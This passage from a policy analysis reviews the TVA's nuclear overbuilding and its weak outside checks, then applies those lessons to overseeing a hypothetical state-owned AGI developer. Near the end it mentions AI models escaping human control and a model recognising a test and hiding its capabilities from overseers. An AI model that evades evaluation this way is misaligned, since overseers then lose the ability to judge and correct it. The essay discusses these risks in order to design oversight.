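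The board then had too few members to vote. S&P Global (2025) reported in October that the board could not move ahead with the resource plan, and that all four of Trump's nominees supported more nuclear power. Their arrival restored the quorum by early 2026. The new board kept the Cumberland coal plant open, although the previous one had been due to vote on replacing it with gas.

The chief executive, Don Moul, also left. In February 2026 Trump said he would make the chief executive's life miserable (Chattanooga Times Free Press, *Reactions to recent departure of TVA boss Moul*). In March Trump proposed a $500,000 limit on TVA salaries, about a tenth of Moul's pay (ExchangeMonitor, *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer*, 2026). Moul announced his retirement weeks later, and TVA appointed an interim successor.

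The President therefore has substantial power over TVA. But he has used it in disputes over hiring, pay and coal, and he can dismiss directors without anyone examining whether a reactor is worth its price. The vacancies also weakened the board's supervision, because the board could not approve or reject a long-term plan until the Senate confirmed new members.

### Which checks are new since 1966

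TVA now has to disclose and explain much more than it did when it ordered Browns Ferry.

| Check | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings, required by the 2004 law | Officers certify the accounts, and an outside auditor examines financial controls | Accurate accounts do not show that a plant is needed |
| Integrated resource plans | TVA compares several forecasts and types of plant, and the public can comment | TVA writes the plan and its own board approves it |
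| A statutory inspector general, appointed by the President since 2000 | Investigators can contradict managers, as at Watts Bar 2 | The inspector general cannot stop spending |
| A part-time board with an audit committee | Directors no longer run the company they supervise | They may depend on managers for information |

These checks also work only if TVA complies with them. In 2017 GAO found that TVA had left required information about its debt-reduction plans out of its performance reports. TVA's resource plan was due in 2024, five years after the last one, but the board did not approve it until August 2026. The public had four weeks to comment on the new draft. The board approved the plan even though, according to WPLN News, the great majority of the roughly 250 people who commented wanted renewable energy instead of more fossil fuel plants.

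WPLN News calls the board TVA's "only regulator", which is accurate for prices and the choice of plants, though the NRC and environmental agencies also regulate TVA. No state commission or federal body approves TVA's rates, and nobody outside TVA can disallow the cost of a failed project or set a deadline for cancelling one. TVA is also still exempt from carrying rivals' power to customers inside its territory.

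If the board votes to build at Clinch River, TVA will need an operating license and enough room under its bond ceiling, but no one outside TVA will have to agree that the reactor is worth building.

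## How much did the lack of outside checks matter?

GAO concluded in 1995 that the kind of oversight other utilities faced "might have resulted in different decisions" at TVA. Its specific arguments concerned only TVA's deferred costs and easy credit. GAO did not examine whether utilities under state commissions had ordered fewer reactors, cancelled them sooner or run them more safely. In a rough comparison with those utilities' records, TVA does much worse on some of these points than on others.

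### Ordering too many reactors

American utilities cancelled more than 120 reactors, most of them ordered by private companies. The fairest comparison for TVA is with neighboring private utilities, because they served the same fast-growing region. The table counts the reactors that six of these utilities had ordered by the mid-1970s.

| Utility | Ordered | Finished | Cancelled | Cancelled by the end of 1979 | Cancelled before construction |
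|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Power | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Carolina Power & Light | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Virginia Power | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama Power | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Georgia Power | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mississippi Power & Light | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 45 | 22 | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| TVA | 17 | 7 | 10, counting Bellefonte | 0 | 0 |

The six companies cancelled 51 percent of their reactors, and TVA failed to finish 59 percent. That is a small difference for so few reactors. TVA's program was the largest, but TVA was also the largest utility. Duke, a smaller utility, still ordered 13 reactors.

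All six companies answered to state commissions, but commissions often did little to test whether a plant was needed. For GAO's *Electricity Planning* (1980), a consultant sent questionnaires to every state in 1979. Of the 41 states that said whether they had made their own forecasts or analyses to test the utilities' figures, only 19 had done so. Only six gave utilities minimum standards for forecasting. Washington and Louisiana did not require a utility to show that it needed a new plant.

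GAO wrote in its summary that most states approved investments with minimal scrutiny of the forecasts, but in the detailed chapter only that some did. The states' answers suggest something in between. Although 22 states had no analysis of their own, 32 said they either made a forecast or checked the utilities' assumptions.

A commission with its own forecasters could also be wrong. In 1977 North Carolina's commission expected peak demand at the state's two main utilities to grow by 6.7 and 6.9 percent a year. That July, TVA forecast that electricity use would grow by 5.4 percent. The commission's forecast was no more cautious than TVA's, though the Carolinas may have had better prospects than Tennessee.

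State regulation could even encourage overbuilding. A private utility earned a return on its investment, so it could earn more by building more. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962. TVA, which had no shareholders, lacked this incentive to order reactors.

Everyone also worked from the same optimistic figures. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) describes the Atomic Energy Commission's review of the industry in 1974, in which the commission thought a reactor could still compete with coal if it cost 40 percent more to build, or if its capacity factor fell from the average of 75 percent to 53 percent. A state reviewer who accepted those numbers would have had little reason to reject a reactor.

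Strong outside checks later limited utilities' building plans in a few states. In 1979 Wisconsin's commission refused to let several utilities build a $1.4 billion reactor, mainly because they could not show that they needed anything so large. In 1974 California's legislature told a new energy commission to make its own forecasts. The commission rejected the forecasts of four of the state's five major utilities, and the utilities cut 8,000 megawatts, or about eight large plants, from their 20-year plans.

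But TVA placed its last order in August 1974, before either state had refused anything in this way. The regulators who supervised most private utilities at the time would probably have approved most of TVA's 17 reactors. Weak outside checks therefore explain little of the over-ordering, unless the comparison is with stricter commissions, which hardly existed yet.

### Stopping too late

TVA's timing was much more unusual. By the end of September 1974, according to Davis, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine more. TVA had ordered four that August. It started building eight reactors between 1976 and 1978, and did not defer any until May 1979.

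The table shows the same gap between TVA and its neighbours. By the end of 1979, the six companies had cancelled 11 reactors, while TVA had cancelled none. The companies dropped 12 of their 23 before construction began, whereas TVA had started building every reactor it cancelled. Alabama Power gave up the last two of its four reactors at Barton in November 1977, a month after TVA began work at Phipps Bend.

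TVA's delay in cancelling reactors was expensive. GAO reports that Virginia Power wrote off about $500 million for its four cancelled reactors, or roughly $140 per kilowatt of planned capacity. TVA lost almost $5 billion on its eight, or about $500 per kilowatt. At Virginia Power's rate, TVA would have lost about $1.4 billion, some $3.5 billion less. This comparison is rough because Virginia Power cancelled two of its reactors in 1977, when prices were lower, and its figure may leave out costs that TVA's includes.

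Lenders probably did more than commissions to make private utilities stop in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission attributed the deferrals to a fall in demand and to inflation, which had made it hard for many utilities to raise money. Demand fell for TVA too, but it was largely spared the trouble raising money. It began selling its bonds to the Federal Financing Bank in 1974, and Congress tripled its borrowing limit in 1975.

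Commissions became more important later in the decade. Wilson and Richardson's *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985) describes how commissions began refusing to let companies recover the full cost of cancelled plants, and sometimes of finished ones. Rising demand then led to more construction, more refusals and lower profits. This reversed the Averch-Johnson effect, and many private utilities began paying customers to use less electricity. Dallas Power and Light could cut demand for about $50 per kilowatt, while new capacity cost $1,000 to $1,500.

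The two political scientists compared one public and one private utility in each of California, Florida and Texas. In all three states, the private company had done more to avoid building plants. When state policy kept Los Angeles's public utility from building plants, it bought into coal plants in Utah and Nevada and a nuclear plant in Arizona. A lay board and the city council set the utility's prices, and one of its officials said of the board's scrutiny, "we educate the board."

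The study compared only three pairs of utilities and relied on interviews because there were almost no reliable figures. It examined conservation rather than reactors, and the public utilities in Jacksonville and San Antonio had less reason to save power because they had spare capacity. The study also cannot separate the effects of public ownership from those of weak supervision, because the two usually went together. Several states told GAO that they were not responsible for reviewing the plans of publicly owned utilities. But public ownership did not always insulate managers. Wilson and Richardson mention that Ontario Hydro, a public utility in Canada, responded to environmental concerns better than TVA did.

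Neighbouring utilities faced the same slowdown in demand as TVA, but as a group they cancelled reactors earlier and at an earlier stage of construction. TVA's late cancellations are the best evidence that its freedom from lenders and commissions cost its customers money. Some private companies were just as slow, however. Duke cancelled its six reactors in 1982 and 1983, about when TVA cancelled its eight, and Mississippi Power & Light did not formally cancel its second reactor at Grand Gulf until 1990, 16 years after starting it.

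### A public builder without TVA's guarantee

A second comparison is the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities in Washington State that was building five reactors in the 1970s. Like TVA, it had no shareholders and could build plants without a state agency agreeing that they were needed. By 1981 it expected the five reactors to cost almost $24 billion, nearly six times its first estimate, and it eventually finished only one of them.

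The federal Bonneville Power Administration backed most of the borrowing for the consortium's first three reactors. The borrowing for the fourth and fifth was backed only by contracts in which 88 local utilities promised to pay even if the reactors never ran.

Lenders without federal backing did stop the consortium, but only after it had borrowed $2.25 billion for its fourth and fifth reactors. In 1981 it could no longer sell bonds for them, and it cancelled both in January 1982, seven months before TVA's first cancellations. In 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, and the consortium defaulted on all of that debt.

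So removing TVA's implicit guarantee might not have made its lenders much more careful. Buyers of the Washington bonds relied on the contracts, much as TVA's lenders relied on its captive customers.

Federal backing does seem to have let builders put off cancelling reactors after work stopped. The consortium halted its federally backed first and third reactors in 1982 and 1983 but kept them in storage, and did not formally give them up until 1994. TVA was doing the same with Watts Bar 2 and Bellefonte over much of that period. The consortium immediately cancelled two other reactors because it could no longer borrow money for them. The comparison is imperfect, because the first and third reactors were well over half built and the two it cancelled immediately were not.

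### Summer and Vogtle

Two more recent projects show that a modern state commission can also fail to control a reactor project. Both used the same new Westinghouse design, and a private utility held the largest share of each.

| Project | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | Construction began in 2013; owners abandoned both in July 2017 | About $9 billion spent |
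| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | In service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late | From $14 billion to more than $30 billion |
| Watts Bar 2, TVA | In service in 2016, four years late | From $2.5 billion to $4.7 billion |

TVA's cost overrun at Watts Bar 2 was 88 percent, and Vogtle's was well over 100 percent. TVA's job was easier in some ways because it was finishing an old reactor that was already about 60 percent built, but the supervised companies clearly did not control costs better.

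In South Carolina, the legislature had weakened the commission's oversight. A 2007 law let the company raise prices during construction once the commission had approved the project, and made it harder to challenge the spending afterwards. The commission approved nine increases. It also depended on the company for information, and the company's chief executive later went to prison for fraud connected with the project.

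The owners did stop quickly once they had a realistic estimate. Westinghouse's bankruptcy filing in March 2017 ended the protection its contract had given them, and they abandoned the reactors four months later. The junior partner, a state-owned utility, voted to stop first. TVA had no partner at Hartsville or Bellefonte to force such a decision.

Supervision also changed who paid. TVA's customers paid for its whole overrun, while investors in Georgia and South Carolina bore part of the cost. Georgia's commission approved a settlement in 2023 that left about $2.6 billion of Vogtle's cost with Georgia Power's shareholders. That was about a quarter of what the company had spent building its share of the plant, close to the fraction that New York had disallowed at Shoreham. In South Carolina, customers had to pay about $2.3 billion over 20 years, and the private company's investors and its new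 owner bore much of the rest of its loss.

### Running reactors badly

The NRC was an outside check on safety at TVA, as it was for every other reactor owner, but TVA still did worse than the others. *Browns Ferry Unit 2* lists eight reactors owned by other utilities that were out of service for more than a year between 1985 and 1990, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Virginia Power's Surry 2. The country had roughly 100 reactors, so about one in twelve of the reactors owned by other utilities had an outage that long, compared with all five of TVA's.

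The NRC's ratings from 1980 to 1986 support the same conclusion. Browns Ferry averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3, the worst of the 11 boiling water plants in the comparison. The next worst, Carolina Power & Light's Brunswick, averaged 2.1, and the best, Vermont Yankee, averaged 1.3. Only 2 percent of Browns Ferry's ratings were 1s, compared with 67 percent of Vermont Yankee's.

The NRC was inconsistent, however. In March 1987 it ordered the two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It had never ordered Browns Ferry to close, though that plant's ratings were much worse than Peach Bottom's, which averaged 2.0. The NRC had binding power over TVA but used it inconsistently, and putting TVA under a state commission would not have fixed that.

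The political scientist Erwin Hargrove looked for the cause inside TVA. In *Prisoners of Myth* (1994), a history of TVA's leaders from 1933 to 1990, he argued that early success had given them a belief in its special mission and competence, and that later leaders kept relying on this belief after conditions had changed. Aubrey Wagner, the obvious example, joined TVA as a young engineer in 1934, when it was building its first dams, and was still chairman when it started its last reactors. Wilson and Richardson similarly argue that TVA's engineers often did brilliantly on problems that had engineering solutions but resisted sharing authority.

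This fits TVA's decision to design and build its own reactors, and its managers' long refusal to believe their own safety staff. But Duke also designed and built its own reactors, and none of them is among those with long outages, so confidence in one's own engineers was evidently not enough to cause the failure. By the mid-1980s Duke had cancelled its other sites and was operating and building at only three, while TVA had tried to build at seven in the 1970s with managers who had almost no experience running a reactor.

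Weak checks may have indirectly made TVA's operations worse by letting it take on more than it could manage. They may also have lengthened the shutdown. Peach Bottom's two reactors were running again by the end of 1989, while TVA's five were idle for an average of nine years. A private owner whose reactor was idle that long would have risked losing its return on the plant.

Customers had a more direct check on Rancho Seco, also among the eight. It belonged to Sacramento's municipal utility, whose board they elected, and in June 1989 they voted to close the reactor permanently. Local control had not made Rancho Seco run well, but it let the people paying for the plant close it, and TVA's customers had no such vote. On the evidence as a whole, though, TVA's poor operation had more to do with its management than with the lack of outside checks.

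### Postponing the bill

TVA differed most clearly from supervised utilities in how long it kept the cost of failed reactors out of its prices. In 1994, assets that TVA had not yet charged to customers equalled 47 percent of its investment in plant and equipment. The average for nine neighbouring private utilities was 3 percent, and none exceeded 5 percent. These companies had different mixes of coal and nuclear plants, and several had cancelled reactors, so neither size nor region is likely to explain such a wide gap.

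TVA recovered the cost of its eight cancelled reactors over ten years, faster than Virginia Power, which took 15 years to recover the cost of its four. But TVA's board also chose when to cancel reactors, and in 1995 it had still not cancelled Watts Bar 2 or Bellefonte, although TVA estimated that finishing them could cost another $8.8 billion.

Political pressure to keep power cheap gave TVA's board a reason to wait. Wilson and Richardson found that city councils watched their utilities' price increases closely but took little interest in most other decisions. Distributors and factories put similar pressure on TVA's board. Private utilities also wanted to avoid angering customers, but they could not make the decision alone.

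Customers eventually paid some of the postponed cost. In 1993 TVA's retail prices were higher than some neighbours' and lower than others'. By 2014, Glozer reports, they were higher than those of all but one of the larger private utilities in the eight states around Tennessee. Postponed costs would explain this change in ranking, although fuel prices and new pollution controls could also have caused it.

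An outside body that decided when TVA had to start charging customers for abandoned reactors would have reduced its debt, but not to the level of neighbouring utilities. GAO estimated that TVA would have had to owe about $13 billion less in 1995 to bring its financing costs into line with theirs. If a commission had made TVA recover the $6.2 billion for Watts Bar 2 and Bellefonte over ten years from 1988, when work at Bellefonte stopped, customers would have paid off about $3.7 billion by 1994, a little over a quarter of that gap. Most of the rest came from TVA's original spending on reactors, which charging customers sooner would not have undone.

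## Applying the case to a state-owned AGI developer

Private companies now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. A state-owned AGI developer is therefore hypothetical. Here the term means a government-owned body that builds advanced AI, funds itself by selling services or borrowing, and has a board that the government appoints but does not direct from day to day.

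A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the system licensing in practice.

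### What people have proposed

Some proposals would make the public a shareholder. By June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent public stake in the major AI companies, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a critical account. Under a milder plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Donald Trump was considering such stakes, though Anthropic was staying out, as Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). *Wind of change*, a June 2026 commentary, describes the voluntary version as a stake of 1 to 5 percent without board seats or votes, which would give the public income but no control. A 50 percent stake could bring control, but the government would then profit from models it also had to judge for safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict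 of interest when it both promoted and licensed reactors.

Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the two companies only if investors abandoned them. The companies' research would move into public bodies like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the computing and charge users for it, under "strict regulation" of how they balanced those charges against raising capital. The computing half would look a lot like TVA, but Schneier and Sanders do not name the regulator, and they reject AGI as a goal.

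A third group of proposals concerns a single national project. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, a new government project and a public-private partnership as possible forms for such a project, and leaves to future research the question of who should lead it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed plan for oversight in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse major steps. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate its risks. But the board would limit itself to technical safety as far as possible, which leaves open who would decide whether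 the project was worth its cost.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both state ownership and central control of AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, also warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

### Six decisions and when refusal is cheap

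The table applies TVA's main decisions to an AGI developer. Most of the bodies in it do not exist.

| Decision | Outside check that could refuse | Evidence it would need | When refusal is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A forecasting office whose estimates the spending plan must fit | Past predictions beside actual results, and sales by customer | Before the developer reserves chips and electricity |
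| Commitment | An investment commission | Full cost, alternatives and cancellation charges | Before it signs contracts |
| Funding | The legislature | Audited results of the last stage | Before the next stage starts |
| Safety | A licensing body | Test results and a reasoned case that the model is safe | Before training, and again before internal use |
| Stopping | The licensing body for danger, the commission for cost | Stopping conditions agreed in advance | At the end of a stage |
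| Disclosure | Auditors whose approval the developer needs to receive its next funds | Incident reports, staff objections and records of how AI does the research | While work is under way |

An AGI developer would have to predict what its next model could do, what customers would pay for it and how fast rivals were moving. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a forecast of how hard the system would be to control, but concedes that nobody has a well-established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. An outside office could still score the developer's earlier forecasts for accuracy. TVA's four consecutive downward revisions would have stood out in such a review. The office would need its own data. GAO's 1978 forecasts were too high partly because they used TVA's inputs.

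A large data center is the commitment most like a reactor order, because it costs a great deal before it earns anything. An investment commission could approve one data center and allow an option on a second, as TVA might have done with reactors at Hartsville. The commission would also ask whether the government could buy the same service from a private company.

Safety review has to start earlier than it did for reactors. A reactor poses little radiation danger until it is fueled and started, so the NRC can still refuse an operating license after construction. An AI model could be stolen, be misused by its developers or escape human control before its release. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes checkpoints before pre-training (the long first phase of learning from data), before the further training that shapes the model's behavior, before internal use, and before the model gets access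 to new systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority.

Congress is considering something narrower for private companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. A release license would not be enough for a state developer that kept its best model for the government's own use. The Commerce Department also answers to the President, who might appoint the developer's board.

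Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which watches over nuclear weapons sites, as an example of how to appoint overseers. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. But the Energy Department can reject the board's recommendations as long as it responds to them. An AGI board would also need the NRC's power to refuse.

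Under the same plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A longer halt would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume. TVA's safety staff had no such power. The investment commission would need a similar power over cost, including setting a date on which a shelved project counted as cancelled. Fines would have little effect, because a state enterprise has no shareholders to bear them.

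Disclosure is already a problem. The White House finalized its framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An overseer would need the same information from a state developer, because the more research AI does, the sooner the next model may arrive.

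Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor the developer can replace has the same weakness as TVA's first inspectors general, whom the board appointed.

### A funding limit for one stage

Congress could have limited TVA to one stage of construction when it raised the bond ceiling to $30 billion in 1979. According to a later GAO breakdown, TVA had already committed $9.3 billion and expected to need $6.4 billion to finish its current construction program, so a ceiling of $15.7 billion would have covered that program. The remaining $14.3 billion was available for later plants. TVA owed about $15 billion by September 1983, so under that lower ceiling it would probably have had to return to Congress in 1984.

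A year after that vote, Congress did divide the money for another energy enterprise, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, into stages. The corporation helped private companies make substitutes for oil and gas from materials such as coal and shale. Rothberg (1983), in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, explains that it could receive up to $88 billion over 12 years, but only $20 billion in the first installment. The rest depended on Congress approving its strategic plan and voting the funds.

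The corporation fell far behind its goals. Congress wanted the country to be able to produce the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987, but Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 would be a major achievement. Oil prices then fell. President Reagan proposed a large spending cut in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation* (1984). Congress took back $7.2 billion that year and voted to close the corporation the next, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. Most of the planned money had not yet been committed. Staged funding helped make this possible, but large budget deficits also made the corporation an easy target for cuts.

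Suppose a state-owned AGI developer plans three models that will cost $10 billion, $30 billion and $90 billion. The legislature authorizes $11 billion, enough for the first model with 10 percent to spare. If the results are poor or alarming and the legislature refuses to fund the second, the public has risked $11 billion of a planned $130 billion.

A limit on debt alone might not restrain an AGI developer. If its first model earned $15 billion a year after running costs, two years of sales would pay for the second without any borrowing. TVA had to borrow because its unfinished reactors earned nothing. The developer's limit would have to cover all spending on the next model, including leased computers, whether the money came from loans or sales. Otherwise the developer could get around it, much as TVA raised money outside its debt ceiling by leasing generators.

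If the first stage takes a year, it costs about $830 million a month. A vote that came two months late would cost up to $1.7 billion, or about 6 percent of the price of the second model, if the developer kept paying for everything in the meantime. The developer could avoid most of that cost by submitting its evidence three months before the money ran out. If the legislature did nothing, spending on new models would stop, whereas under Congress's short-lived 1959 rule for TVA, inaction counted as approval.

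The legislature could still approve every request, as Congress did with all four increases in TVA's ceiling. It could also authorize several stages at once to avoid repeated votes. A funding limit gives legislators a chance to refuse, but they also need independent evidence and a political reason to do so.

### Where the comparison holds

If a state-owned developer earned enough from its services, it could escape the yearly budget vote as TVA did. It would also employ many of the people best able to judge its work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a national project might draft many or even most of the staff of the private laboratories. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project show how much national prestige could be at stake, and managers who believe in a historic mission may find it hard to stop the project.

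Employees would probably notice safety problems first. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organization's incentives to favor its less cautious assessments. She suggests copying an NRC procedure in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. A representative could present the objection so that the employee stayed anonymous, which could have helped protect the TVA safety reviewers who were harassed.

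### Where it breaks down

TVA could sell power only within its territory, but an AGI developer might sell worldwide and earn far more, which would weaken any control that depended on its need for money. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the leading companies will ever make a lasting profit, because a new model loses its value within months. If they are right, a state developer would need regular help from taxpayers, and the legislature would again vote on its funding each year.

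That pace would also weaken outside checks. TVA's reactors took a decade or more to build, so Congress could hold a hearing two years late and still affect some of the spending. An AGI developer could finish a model and start another between two annual reviews, so some limits would have to take effect automatically.

AI has no mature licensing body. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees and can require reactor designers to show that a design's expected rate of large core meltdowns is below one in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers cannot yet make full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. Before passing a strict licensing rule, legislators should therefore know that it could stop the project for a long time.

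TVA's customers could repay its losses over decades, but if an advanced AI system escaped human control, people might not be able to undo the damage. A prudence review after the event, like the one at Shoreham, would then be of little use.

TVA also could not use a surplus reactor against its political opponents. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could secretly give one party early access to new models before an election and deny it to the other. Under state ownership, the President might not need a private company's cooperation. The President's right to dismiss directors, one of the few real outside powers over TVA, could become a way to seize control of the system. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the scope of her plan. The TVA record is mostly about waste and safety, so it offers little help with this danger.

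### Objections to strong checks

Reviews take time, and a rival country may not wait. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that a single national project would at least end the race between domestic companies, which can lead each to lower its safeguards when a competitor does. She also proposes developing ways to verify an international agreement so that rivals could slow down together. Poor quality assurance at Watts Bar delayed TVA by a decade instead of saving time. But TVA was not racing anyone, so its history cannot show how much delay would be worth accepting in a race to build AGI.

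More overseers also mean more people who could leak secrets. To limit that risk, a small board could work inside the project with the same access as its contractors, and an inspector general could publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. Secrecy would still limit where workers could report concerns. Workers at Watts Bar could telephone the NRC, but workers on a classified project might have no one to call except the official overseers. Those overseers would therefore need oversight too.

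Overseers can be captured by the enterprise or used by politicians. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal of Anthropic's model "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Clear legal standards, published reasons and a right to appeal in court would make such abuse harder. The opposite risk is that a check becomes a formality. GAO found that federal regulators had historically approved the Bonneville Power Administration's proposed rates, although its customers still considered the right to appeal critical.

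The last objection is that too few outsiders understand the technology. People with experience in both AI and auditing are rare. Hastings-Woodhouse cites informal polling at a leading machine learning conference, where many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". She suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Reviewing costs takes less specialized knowledge. TVA's yearly figures for Watts Bar 1 were enough to cast doubt on its estimates.

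Safety is harder to judge from outside. The NRC relied on TVA's own inspections, and its oversight failed when those inspections were poor. AI overseers who relied on the developer's tests would have a further problem, because a model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. They would need direct access to the model and enough computing power to run their own tests.
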